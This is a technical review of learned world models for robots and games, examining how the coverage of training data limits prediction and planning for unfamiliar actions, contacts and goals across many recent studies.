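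The second game, a scenario of the shooter Doom, was a stricter test. The player moves left or right to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room, and a game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model, which predicted the next code and whether the player would die. In the real game, the controller survived for 1,092 steps on average, well above the 750 required to solve the task and the 210 averaged by random play. If the recorded random games also averaged about 210 steps, the training data contained some two million frames.

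Random play works in this game because the important events happen even without skilled play. The monsters shoot whether or not the player moves well, and a few random steps to either side show what the controls do. Even so, some controllers found movements that made fireballs vanish in the model but not in the game. Making the model's predictions more random reduced this problem.

Ha and Schmidhuber write that random data was enough because their tasks were "relatively simple." In a difficult environment, they write, an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned to navigate strategically. They therefore propose repeating the whole process, with each new agent collecting data for the next model, though neither of their games required a second round.

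In a physical counterpart, *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016) recorded ten robot arms making about 59,000 random pushing motions. The 1.5 million frames, taken at ten a second, cover about 42 hours of robot time. Each arm had a bin of ten to twenty objects and alternated between random pushes and random sweeps toward the middle, which kept objects from piling up along the edges. People replaced the objects after roughly 4,000 interactions.

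The model received two images, along with the arm's starting position and future actions. The researchers trained it to predict 8 frames and tested it on up to 18. Its videos stayed plausible for a little over ten frames, or about one second, and became blurrier with time. It also responded sensibly to actions the arm had not taken. With objects absent from the training data, it predicted no motion when the researchers set the action to zero, and more motion when they made it 150% larger. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model had learned from random pushing to use its action input.

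*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) used video prediction of this kind to plan pushes on a real robot, including pushes of objects it had not seen in training. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to grasping and folding, for which simple random actions were not enough. With movements drawn from a bell curve, the robot mostly learned to push and drag, because it rarely picked anything up or folded a cloth by chance. After the researchers added a reflex that closed the gripper whenever it came close to the table, about 20% of the recordings with rigid objects included some kind of grasp. Cloth needed a further adjustment because the random movements tended to tangle it.

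The dataset contained 20,000 recordings of pushing and 15,000 with the gripper, and the model predicted 13 frames from two. The planner rejected actions outside the range seen in training and replanned after every step in most tests. Pushes of 15 centimeters succeeded 83% of the time, and pushes of 30 centimeters 66% of the time with the best method of tracking the object. A push counted as a success if the object ended within about 7.5 centimeters of the goal, so a 15-centimeter push could succeed by moving the object about half that distance.

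In a broader test of ten pushing and grasping tasks and six folding tasks, the system succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 19% for a hand-programmed routine. It also predicted the folding of a pair of shorts after seeing only towels. But it sometimes confused soft objects with hard ones, probably because it had too little data, and the researchers had to tell it which kind was in the bin. The tasks were fairly short and usually involved touching only one or two objects.

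This history supports the claim that early models depended on settings where crude exploration worked, but not the stronger claim that those settings were low-dimensional. The positions and orientations of ten objects alone span $10^{60}$ cells. The 59,000 pushes covered almost none of them, yet the models still worked on new arrangements and new objects.

### When a few inputs are enough

A likely reason is that the outcome of a push rarely depends on everything in the bin. The count of $10^{25}$ cells allows every factor to depend on every combination of the others. If each of 25 factors instead depends on only three inputs, each one needs a table of $10^3$ cells, and all the tables together have

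$$25\times10^3=25{,}000\ \text{cells}.$$

Each transition fills one cell in each of the 25 tables. If every combination of inputs were equally likely, about 11,000 transitions would fill every table, which takes six minutes at 30 transitions a second. Almost none of the full combinations of 25 values would be recorded, but the model would not need them.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses this structure to create new training data. In the paper's example, a robot's two arms don't affect each other's motion while they are far apart, so the left arm's movement from one recording and the right arm's from another can form a new, physically valid transition. With $m$ independent parts, $n$ recordings give $n^m$ combinations, so a thousand recordings of two arms give a million.

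The arms can touch, however, and in a model that has to hold in every situation, even one possible collision makes each arm's next position depend on the other arm. Pitis and colleagues observe that such a global model connects nearly every part to every other. Their method therefore looks for independence only in the current situation. It rejects a recombination if the parts were interacting in the original recordings or would interact in the recombined one. The added data helped agents learn several tasks from less real experience, although these agents learned policies directly and did not plan with a world model.

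The earlier example of a robot's hand that moves independently of a cup has a formal counterpart in the work of Nam and colleagues. They divide the dynamics into *regimes*, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Let $z_{k,t}$ be the $k$-th factor of the state at time $t$, and let $u_{k,t}$ be the few state and action values that affect it. In regime $r$, a rule $T_{k,r}$ determines the factor's next value:

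$$z_{k,t+1}=T_{k,r}(u_{k,t})$$

Their result needs four conditions:

1. The state contains everything relevant, and the environment's rules do not change between training and use.
2. The model can tell which regime applies and which inputs matter, and training recovers each rule on the inputs that the data covers.
3. Each rule has only a few inputs.
4. In every regime, each small group of inputs that comes up in use also occurred in training.

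Let $\epsilon_{k,r}$ be the largest error in the learned rule for factor $k$ on its covered inputs. Then the error of a single prediction for $K$ factors is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{1,r}^2+\epsilon_{2,r}^2+\dots+\epsilon_{K,r}^2}$$

even if the training data never contained that combination of state and action. With 25 factors and an error of at most 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.05. The proof is short, because condition 4 means that no rule ever receives an unfamiliar input, and the errors of the separate factors then add up like the sides of a right triangle.

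Nam and colleagues therefore conclude that covering all combinations of state and action is "neither realistic nor necessary". Some exploration is still necessary because the small groups of inputs include actions. The corridor walker who always steps right provides no data on any other step, so combinations are missing even from a group of just two inputs, position and step, and sparsity cannot make up for them.

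Condition 2 is also hard to meet. If a robot's hand is always next to the cup in the recordings, a model can predict the hand's next position from the cup's position about as well as from the hand's own. The model may then rely on the cup's position and fail as soon as the hand and cup are apart. Nam and colleagues present their result as an illustration of one favorable case and do not claim that a model can find the right rules from expert recordings alone.

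### Why contact makes the groups larger

The argument is harder to apply to contact, because contact connects factors that are otherwise separate. Suppose a robot's fingertip pushes a box across an even table. If the model has learned that only relative positions matter, the box's next movement depends on the fingertip's position relative to the box (two numbers) and how the fingertip is moving (two more). These four numbers give $10^4$ cells, or six minutes of pushing.

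If the box also leans against a second box, the second box's relative position and angle add three inputs. The group then has $10^7$ cells and takes almost four days to cover. A third box raises the count to $10^{10}$ cells, which take 11 years. As before, these are extreme bounds, and a good model of friction would need far less data. But each additional object in contact multiplies the count by a thousand, whereas an object elsewhere on the table adds nothing.

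The relevant data is also harder to get because three boxes rarely end up touching in a particular way by accident. A small error in a predicted position can then make the model apply the rule for free motion to a box that is about to be hit. Pitis and colleagues use the example of the opening shot in billiards, which is an extreme case because all the balls start packed together. Later in the game, most balls move independently most of the time.

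*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) assumes that objects interact with one another so rarely that these interactions can be ignored, so the main task left is to detect which objects the robot affects. The paper considers this assumption reasonable for some manufacturing processes and notes that other settings remain a significant challenge for most heuristic methods. Nam and colleagues also regard contact as the harder case. In their experiments, even models that received the true state did worse on new goals that required contact.

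## What do controlled experiments show outside the training behavior?

In a simulator, researchers can choose a world model's training data, have it predict the results of actions that aren't in the recorded data, and compare its predictions with what happens. Two 2026 studies did this with models that learn from images. Hansen and Wang gave one large model new data from several sources and measured which source helped most. Nam and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the goal.

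### One model for 200 tasks

Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. Its 65,600 recordings include the true actions and rewards, and every task has a live simulator. They trained their model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

The dataset builds on a benchmark with only 4,000 demonstrations, all from experts, and Hansen and Wang consider that lack of variety a significant source of errors. They added random actions, human play, recordings of the agent doing nothing, and expert actions they had flipped, scaled, repeated or mixed with noise. They often switched between these behaviors partway through a recording. For example, noise might push the agent off its usual path, and the expert would then take over and show how to recover.

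The model is a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4. About 100 million of the parameters belong to the *tokenizer*, which has an encoder that compresses each frame into a code and a decoder that turns codes back into frames. The remaining 250 million are used to predict the next code from recent codes and the action, and to predict rewards.

### Three kinds of failure

Hansen and Wang define a hallucination as a forecast that looks fluent but departs from the true dynamics. They distinguish three kinds and link each to a different stage of the model. In a *perceptual* failure, the tokenizer misrepresents the scene, so the forecast is wrong from the start. In *action marginalization*, the model ignores the action it receives. To detect this, they replace each action with one from another recording and measure the one-step error again. If the error rises by less than 10%, they count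 the action as ignored. In *scene divergence*, a rollout is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

They also propose three warning signals that need no extra network or labels: the error left by the tokenizer's compression, the instability of the denoising process as it generates a frame, and the disagreement among forecasts from different random seeds. Each signal has a rank correlation with rollout accuracy of about 0.80 in magnitude, and tasks with a strong signal tend to have poor rollouts.

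Hansen and Wang tested whether a signal can identify failing tasks by calculating how often it ranks a failing task above a sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor of failure | Action ignored | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Denoising instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
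| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signals work well, but the table gives only mixed support to the hypothesis behind them, that hallucinations concentrate where training data is sparse. The last two rows measure coverage most directly, yet they are the worst predictors of scene divergence. The amount of motion predicts it about as well as the new signals do, so the signals may partly detect scenes that are hard to predict with any amount of data. However, both direct measures of coverage are crude, because a task can have many frames that all show the same behavior, and two images can be close together even though they require very different predictions.

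### Fifty new recordings per task

The main experiment compared the data sources mentioned earlier. For each source, Hansen and Wang fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 50 recordings from each of 20 tasks, the ten unseen ones and ten familiar ones. For the curiosity-driven source, the agent used the model to plan toward futures with high tokenizer error, so that it would visit places the model represented badly.

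The table shows results on the unseen tasks. The middle columns give rollout accuracy in decibels above a forecast that repeats the last frame, first on new expert recordings and then on new human play. An agent that acts at random without a model scores 0.118 on planning.

| New data | Expert test | Human-play test | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.163 |
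| Random actions | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.362 |
| All sources | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.390 |

Random and expert data nearly tied in average accuracy, but their results on the two tests were opposite. Expert data was better by 0.9 decibels for predicting expert play, and random data was better by 0.6 decibels for predicting human play. Human play was by far the best source for predicting more human play. Accuracy depended on how closely the training behavior matched the test behavior, as the coverage bounds would suggest.

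The planner scored 0.228 with fifty random recordings per task, below the 0.276 it scored with no new data. Curiosity-driven exploration reached about 90% of the expert score without a skilled demonstrator. Each task had few trials, so small differences between these scores mean little. On the ten familiar tasks, recordings of an agent doing nothing raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316, more than random actions did, even though such recordings cannot contain new information about what actions do.

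### Is hallucination a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". That is plausible if coverage means having data close to what the model will be asked to predict. Their results fit less well with the idea that the most exploratory data is best.

Random data led to worse planning than expert data, even though its actions were more varied. This is partly because, as noted earlier, the planning test mostly concerns the paths to the goal, which a random agent may never reach. Other parts of the system may also have favored the expert data. The planner evaluates only 32 candidate action sequences and refines them over three rounds, starting from the suggestion of a policy trained to imitate recordings. If fine-tuning also updated that policy, expert data would have given the search a better starting point than random data, regardless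 of what the model had learned about the dynamics. The planner also needs reward predictions, and a random agent rarely earns a reward in a difficult task.

The paper's "coverage-aware training" is a weaker test of the claim than its name suggests, because it adds no new transitions. It samples all tasks equally, whereas the model normally trains more on tasks with more frames. On the 200 training tasks, this improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average and made the model more sensitive to actions. Rare data therefore benefits from a larger share of training, but the result is not evidence about combinations that are missing altogether. On the unseen tasks, the change made no difference to rollouts before fine-tuning.

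The tokenizer caused most of the failure on those unseen tasks. Before fine-tuning, it reconstructed real frames with an accuracy of only 17 decibels, and a model that cannot reproduce the current frame is unlikely to predict the next one correctly. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the part that predicts codes on random data, rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they fine-tuned the tokenizer as well, rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame. Even recordings of an agent doing nothing were enough to gain 13 decibels.

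This is still a coverage problem in one sense, because the tokenizer was not trained on those scenes. Wan 2.1, a publicly available tokenizer trained on far more video, restored the same frames at 36.6 decibels without any fine-tuning. Engineers can get the more varied pictures this requires from ordinary video, but learning the effects of actions requires someone to try them. Hansen and Wang also note that they tested a single model size and only simulated tasks, so their results may not carry over to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

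### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues designed their benchmark, AnyGoal, to separate unfamiliar combinations from unfamiliar objects and places. They started with four common simulated tasks whose training data consists of goal-directed expert behavior, and created eight variants with different goals:

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In the variant TR-Route, it follows a triangular route instead.
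- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked pose. In Avoid-T, it goes to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it lays the block across the marked T to form a plus sign, and in Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the mark.
- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg, it moves around the box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out.
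- In Cube, a gripper picks up a cube and moves it. In Cube-Hop, it travels and turns without moving the cube, and in Cube-Diagonal it grasps the cube by opposite edges.

One check tested whether the individual parts were familiar by comparing each factor in the new recordings, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, with the same factor in the training data. At least 95% of the new values had to lie within the central 99% of the training values, at least 95% had to fall where the training data is not extremely sparse, and 99% had to lie between the lowest and highest training values. The last requirement was dropped for angles that wrap around, since they have no true minimum or maximum. Every factor in every variant passed. A separate check estimated how common each full combination of state and action is in the training data, since a combination can be rare even if each value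 in it is common.

The checks cover the agent's position and the block's position, but not the agent's position relative to the block, which matters most for a push. Cube-Diagonal deliberately introduces a kind of grasp that the training data lacks. AnyGoal therefore tests new contacts as well as new combinations of familiar ones. The last section's argument about rules with few inputs requires each small group of inputs to have occurred in training, and the contact tasks may not meet that condition.

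### From Push-T to Avoid-T

Avoid-T should be easier than Push-T because the agent only has to move through empty space. The expert recordings contain plenty of movement in every direction, but they rarely show an agent leaving the block alone and heading for a corner.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that learn from images. LeWM and SMWM learn their own codes for images and predict the next code. DINO-WM also predicts the next code, but its codes come from a fixed, pretrained image encoder. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future video. In each trial, the planner had up to 50 steps to reach a goal taken from 25 steps later in a recording.

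| Model | Push-T success | Avoid-T success | One-step error, Avoid-T ÷ Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 85% | 27% | 1.4 |
| SMWM | 85% | 85% | 1.6 |
| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | 1.1 |
| DriftWorld | 43% | 0% | 0.7 |
| IRASim | 5% | 0% | 0.8 |

Four of the five models did much worse or failed completely, although their prediction errors changed little. Three models that received the true state instead of images succeeded in at least 99% of trials, so the task itself is not the obstacle.

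The comparison between LeWM and SMWM suggests that the encoder causes the problem. The two models use the same architecture for encoding and predicting, apart from the number of past frames, and did equally well on Push-T. But only SMWM trains its codes so that another network can infer the action from two consecutive codes, which forces them to include information about what the agent controls. In Avoid-T, the start and the goal differ only in the agent's position, so a planner that compares codes will struggle if the encoder gives that position little weight.

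### Free movement and contact

Three of the models receive the true state directly, so their results don't depend on an encoder. The state consists of 2 to 33 numbers, depending on the task, such as positions, angles and joint readings. Of these three models, the table includes only the one that uses LeWM's prediction network. Each prediction covers five simulator steps.

| New task | Contact needed | Error, new ÷ original task | Success, original → new |
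|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | no | 0.05 | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid-T | no | 1.2 | 93% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | no | 1.5 | 74% → 92% |
| Cube-Hop | no | 14 | 30% → 95% |
| Stack-T | yes | 476 | 93% → 71% |
| Anti-goal | yes | 52 | 93% → 81% |
| Extract-Peg | yes | 54 | 74% → 17% |
| Cube-Diagonal | yes | 940 | 30% → 19% |

Planning holds up or improves when the agent moves freely, but it gets worse when the agent has to push, pull or grasp in a new way, and prediction error then often rises 10- to 1,000-fold. The other two true-state models show the same pattern in planning. Cube-Hop is an exception on prediction, since its error rose 14-fold without harming planning. Nam and colleagues point out that free movement usually offers many routes to a goal, so a plan can work despite an imperfect forecast, while few action sequences work when the task involves contact.

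The ratios are huge partly because the starting errors were tiny. On Push-T, the model in the table had a mean squared error of 0.000005, so a 476-fold increase gives only about 0.002. On Insert-Peg, the same kind of model started with an error of 0.0035 and still reached the goal in 74% of trials. Among the image-based models, whose starting errors were mostly larger, single predictions on the contact tasks got at most eight times worse.

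The absolute errors are more informative than the ratios. On Insert-Peg, the three true-state models had errors of 0.0035, 0.0094 and 0.054. Multiplying each error by that model's ratio for Extract-Peg gives 0.19 for all three. The 15-fold difference in accuracy on the expert's behavior disappeared outside it. The models share their training data but not their architecture, which suggests that the data limited their accuracy on Extract-Peg.

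Planning also fails most clearly on Extract-Peg. Success fell from 71–74% to 17–25% for the three true-state models, and from 70% to 24% for the best image-based model. Some of this drop may come from the task being harder, but it is difficult to say how much without a reference model trained on peg extraction. Cube-Hop, by contrast, is easier, and success rose from 30% to 95%, largely because the gripper no longer has to move the cube.

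Planning from the true state does not always work better than planning from images. On the original Cube task, SMWM with image input succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 30% for the best true-state model. The planner minimizes the distance between the predicted state and the goal, and that distance is not necessarily a good guide for choosing actions when the state is a list of exact positions and angles.

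### Better forecasts, worse plans

In TwoRoom, the only thing that changes is where the agent is, and the positions in TR-Route all occur in the training data. The images are therefore familiar too. Every image-based model predicted 25 steps of TR-Route more accurately than 25 steps of the original task, yet planning got worse for three of the five:

| Model | 25-step error, TR-Route ÷ TwoRoom | TwoRoom success | TR-Route success |
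|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.94 | 89% | 81% |
| SMWM | 0.19 | 100% | 100% |
| DINO-WM | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |
| DriftWorld | 0.01 | 90% | 73% |
| IRASim | 0.82 | 76% | 62% |

On the new task, DriftWorld's prediction error fell by a factor of 100, but its success rate dropped by 17 percentage points. The error may have fallen only because a route through open space is easier to predict than one that squeezes through a gap. The error also covers only the actions in the recordings, while the planner tries hundreds of others.

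Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned codes distort the distances and action effects that a planner needs. For DriftWorld and IRASim, the planner's measure of success may also matter. It compares predicted and desired images pixel by pixel, and when two predictions both show the agent far from the goal, it barely distinguishes the closer one from the farther one. The planner's search may also contribute. It refines 300 candidates over 30 rounds, and Tian and colleagues found that at these settings further search had already begun to replace good plans with bad ones.

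### Measuring the response to an action

Nam and colleagues also tested directly whether expert data makes a model less responsive to actions. They took a recorded state $s$ and action $a$, replaced the action with each of nine alternatives $a'$ from a fixed set $A$, and measured how far the internal representation $\phi$ moved:

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'\in A}\lVert\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')\rVert$$

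They applied this measure to LeWM in all four original tasks. Sensitivity was lower where the goal constrained the expert, such as on the way to the gap in TwoRoom or while carrying the peg toward the slot.

But low sensitivity can be correct, because different actions sometimes have the same result. The measure compares the model's predictions only with one another, not with actual outcomes.

In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) returned a simulation of soft objects to the same state, substituted a different command and compared the resulting images. In 41.5% of 3,000 cases, the two images were identical, even though the particles in the simulator had moved by slightly different amounts. In those cases, the images give a model trained on them no basis for distinguishing the two commands.

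Even in the 579 cases with the most visible differences, the model's prediction changed far too little. The typical change, measured as a squared distance, was 0.5% of the correct size in one training run and 2.2% in another. The simulator had sampled a new command every three frames, so an expert's habits are not an obvious explanation. The actions' small effects on the image may be enough to make a model ignore its action input.

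Hansen and Wang's swapped-action test has the advantage of comparing predictions with a real outcome. It gave no sign that expert data makes a model ignore actions. A wrong action roughly doubled the one-step error whether the model had been fine-tuned on expert or random data. However, their model had already trained on varied behavior in 200 other tasks, while LeWM learned only from expert recordings.

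### Exploring near the expert's path

The two studies establish that accuracy on the recorded behavior poorly predicts accuracy on other behavior, even when every object and position is familiar. They also show that missing data is only one cause of bad plans, since an encoder can fail to preserve the agent's position and a planner can misuse a good forecast. They do not show how much exploration would fix the contact failures. Hansen and Wang varied the data and Nam and colleagues varied the goals, but neither study varied both.

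A small experiment by Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, comes closer to that question. They retrained the prediction network of an existing world model on 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: a uniform grid over the workspace, an expert, or the same expert with random noise added to its actions. Then they changed a single action slightly, reset the simulator to the same state, and compared the predicted effect of the change, $\hat\Delta$, with the true effect $\Delta$:

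$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the change scores 1. Five steps after the change, the results were:

| Training data | Pushing a cube | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 2.28 | 1.53 |
| Expert | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Expert with noise | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Models trained on the broadest data did worst on both tasks. The test followed the paths of a trained agent, and most of the data in a uniform grid lies away from those paths. For peg insertion, the model trained on pure expert data did worse than one that ignores the change, and adding noise to the data cut the error nearly in half. Noise helped less consistently for pushing, where the model trained on noisy data did worse than the one trained on expert data both one step and ten steps after the change.

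*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a comparison in which the variety in the training data was more natural. Each of two models trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 attempts by a robot policy, including failures. One model's attempts came from an early, more varied version of the policy, and the other's came from the final, narrower version. Both models used the same frozen image encoder, so differences in perception cannot explain the result. The model with the more varied attempts predicted new recordings better at every horizon on both tasks. However, those recordings came from many versions of the policy, so the test favored broad training data, just as Gaggar and colleagues' test favored data near the expert's path.

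## Do large pretrained video models escape the problem?

Most of the models in the last section learned only from recordings of simulated tasks, and training on far more video might fill the gaps. *Pretraining* means first training a model on a large general collection, often video with no record of actions. Engineers then *fine-tune* the model on a smaller set of recordings from the robot or game they care about. A model pretrained on many videos of falling objects may not need a recording of a particular robot dropping a particular cup. The best support for this idea comes from work on Minecraft, though work on robot arms provides the best evidence against it.

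### Learning the controls from a few labeled hours

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, a two-billion-parameter model, on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. OpenAI had collected the videos from contractors, along with their key presses and mouse movements. To find out how many of these action records the model needs, Hafner and colleagues hid most of them. The model still trained on all the videos, but it received a learned placeholder wherever the actions were hidden.

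The idea is that a model can learn what can happen next from unlabeled video, and then needs labels only to learn which action leads to which outcome. Someone who watches footage of the corridor walker without action labels can see that each step moves the walker one cell left or right. A few labeled steps then show which button moves it left and which moves it right.

The researchers tested each model on held-out recordings. It received 320 real frames and the players' next actions, and had to predict the following 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. They scored the forecasts with PSNR and with SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels. They then rescaled each score $P$ so that a model trained without any actions gets 0% and a model trained with all of them gets 100%:

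$$\text{share}=\frac{P-P_{\text{none}}}{P_{\text{all}}-P_{\text{none}}}$$

If the model without actions scored 20 decibels and the fully labeled one 25, for example, a share of 76% would mean 23.8 decibels.

With ten labeled hours, the model reached 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. With 100 hours, about 4% of the data, it reached 85% and 100%. The labeled hours were the first in the dataset, so they contained fewer players and game worlds than a random sample would have.

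A second experiment tested whether a model that learns the controls in one place can apply them in others. Minecraft players spend most of their time in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. They can also travel to the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on videos of all three but gave it actions only for the Overworld. On the Nether and the End, it reached 76% of the fully labeled model's PSNR and 80% of its SSIM, on the same rescaled measure.

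This model had no action data for two of the three regions and still predicted most of what the actions did there. A bound based on visit counts would have given no guarantee for those two regions. But the controls work the same way in every region, so the model only had to apply a rule it had already learned to different scenery. The test actions also came from people playing normally, so the experiment doesn't test actions that players rarely take. Over 0.8 seconds, the main effect of the test actions is probably to move the player's view.

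### How varied was the play?

The 2,541 hours of recordings contain about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second. Dreamer 4's input for each frame consists of 23 keys and buttons, each pressed or not, and one of 121 mouse movements, which allows about a billion combinations. The recordings therefore can't contain every combination even once, let alone in every situation. They don't need to cover every combination because many inputs, such as walking forward and turning left, have separate effects.

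The play was still much broader than expert demonstrations of a single task. It included long sessions of free play as well as mining, crafting and trips to the other two dimensions. People at play also look around, change their minds and make mistakes, so the recordings presumably contain many different actions in similar situations. Few robotics laboratories could match this amount of play data.

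Hafner and colleagues also took care not to bias the model toward success. When they later trained an agent, half of the sequences they used showed a player completing one of 20 chosen tasks. They left these sequences out when training the model's predictions "to avoid optimistic generations".

In a freer test of the finished model, a human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, and succeeded in 14. The player completed five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model by the companies Decart and Etched, and none in Lucid, another earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures that the player never built. This resembles action marginalization, since a player who has placed several blocks in a row usually goes on to build something.

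This is better evidence than the short forecasts, because the player's choices didn't follow any recording. The tasks are ordinary ones in Minecraft, though. The model is also far from a full copy of the game. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change on their own.

The researchers also trained a version on 180 hours of robot recordings and let people control the robot arm in the generated video. The arm flipped a bowl, pressed a ball onto a plate and threw a bowl. These are selected examples with no reported success rate. The training data also included failures from a robot that was still learning, as well as human demonstrations.

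### Genie and other generated worlds

The best-known interactive world models come from Google DeepMind's Genie series. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes Genie 3 as a general-purpose model that can generate diverse interactive environments. A prototype based on Genie 3 became available to US subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan in January 2026. Genie 3's successor, *Genie 4*, turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore and change in real time.

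Large pretrained video models generate a far wider range of scenes than a Minecraft model, but that is only weak evidence that they correctly predict the results of unusual actions. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. They add that such models, trained on varied real video and games, still struggle with the precise physics of object interactions.

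Camera movement is also among the easiest actions for training data to cover. Almost any video filmed with a moving camera shows how the view changes as the camera turns or moves forward, whatever the person filming intended. Far fewer videos show a fingertip pressing against the rim of a cup at a particular angle.

A world generated from a text prompt also has no original to compare it with. If a user opens a door in an imaginary castle, the model can generate any plausible room behind it, but a robot's planner needs an accurate prediction of what is behind the actual door.

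### Ten stable minutes from a few hours of play

Long, stable forecasts don't require a large pretrained model. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model for each of six real tasks with a two-armed robot, including pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of objects. The model for grasping a mug takes up 176 megabytes. The models produced stable video for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card.

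The data for each task was about 600 episodes of 200 steps, or roughly 3.3 hours of recorded motion, which one person could collect in around six hours. For a simulated version of the T-pushing task, a script instead generated 10,000 episodes of random interaction to make sure the data covered enough situations. Wang and colleagues also restricted some of the robot's movements. In T-pushing, for example, the arms could move only in a plane, which left fewer dimensions for the data to cover.

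To keep forecasts stable, the researchers added a little noise to the past frames during training, much as diffusion forcing does. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and their accuracy measurements cover only 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Over that period, their model's PSNR averaged 25.8 decibels. A version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same data scored 18.9, and a community reimplementation of Dreamer 4 trained from scratch scored 20.8. The researchers used the default settings for both, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

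The simulator also produced training data for robot policies. People controlled the simulated robot and recorded 100 demonstrations per task. One type of policy averaged 87.9% after training on these recordings and 90.3% after training on real ones. A second type scored 76.2% with simulated data and 73.6% with real data. A third, a large pretrained policy called π0.5, did clearly worse with simulated data, scoring 73.1% against 88.8% with real data.

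When Wang and colleagues ran policies in both the simulator and the real world, the scores correlated between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator. All the starting positions resembled those in the training data, and the policies imitated people trying to do the task. Within those limits, six hours of varied play was enough for the simulator's scores to track the real ones.

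### Testing robot models on actions no expert took

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six robot world models on a wider range of actions. All six had already learned from large collections of robot recordings or first-person human video. The researchers fine-tuned each one on expert demonstrations of 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot. They then gave it 1,750 action sequences of five kinds, in a test they call WorldEcho:

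- *Demonstrated actions* repeat what the expert did in the same situation.
- *Cross-state replay* takes an expert's actions and applies them from a different starting state, where they may fail.
- *Local perturbation* makes small changes to an expert's actions.
- *Policy rollout* uses the actions of a trained robot policy.
- *Feasible-space sampling* draws actions from the whole range that the robot can carry out.

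RoboTwin carried out each sequence from the same starting state, which showed what should have happened.

To compare the predicted video with the true one, Chen and colleagues used a network that estimates the position and orientation of each gripper in every frame. On videos from the simulator, its average error was 3.3 millimeters and 1.4 degrees. If $\hat p$ and $p$ are the predicted and true positions of a gripper and $\theta$ is the angle between its predicted and true orientations, the error for a pair of frames is

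$$d=\sqrt{w_p^2\,\lVert\hat p-p\rVert^2+w_R^2\,\theta^2},$$

where $w_p$ and $w_R$ set the relative weight of position and rotation. The frames don't have to line up exactly in time. A procedure called dynamic time warping finds the best match between the two sequences while keeping the frames in order, so a correct movement that comes slightly late costs little. The average of $d$ over the matched frames is the trajectory error, expressed in meters.

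A trajectory means little if the arm has become a blur, so each video must also pass four checks: image quality, smooth motion, visible grippers and intact arms. The *gated error* is the trajectory error for videos that pass all four and a fixed 0.3 meters for those that fail any. In a test on 40 clips, lower trajectory error went with higher human ratings of how well the motion matched the true motion (rank correlation −0.83).

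All six models had a higher gated error on actions that departed from the expert's than on demonstrated actions, by 0.022 to 0.048 meters. They moved the robot less accurately, with the trajectory error alone rising by 0.010 to 0.035 meters. They also drew the robot badly more often, and the share of videos that failed a visual check rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. At 0.3 meters per failure, this adds roughly 0.01 to 0.02 meters to the gated error.

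The test measures only the motion of the robot's arms, which is the most direct effect of a command. It does not check whether a cup tipped over. One example suggests that errors with objects can be worse. A robot policy failed to pick up a cup in the simulator, but a world model given the same actions showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents.

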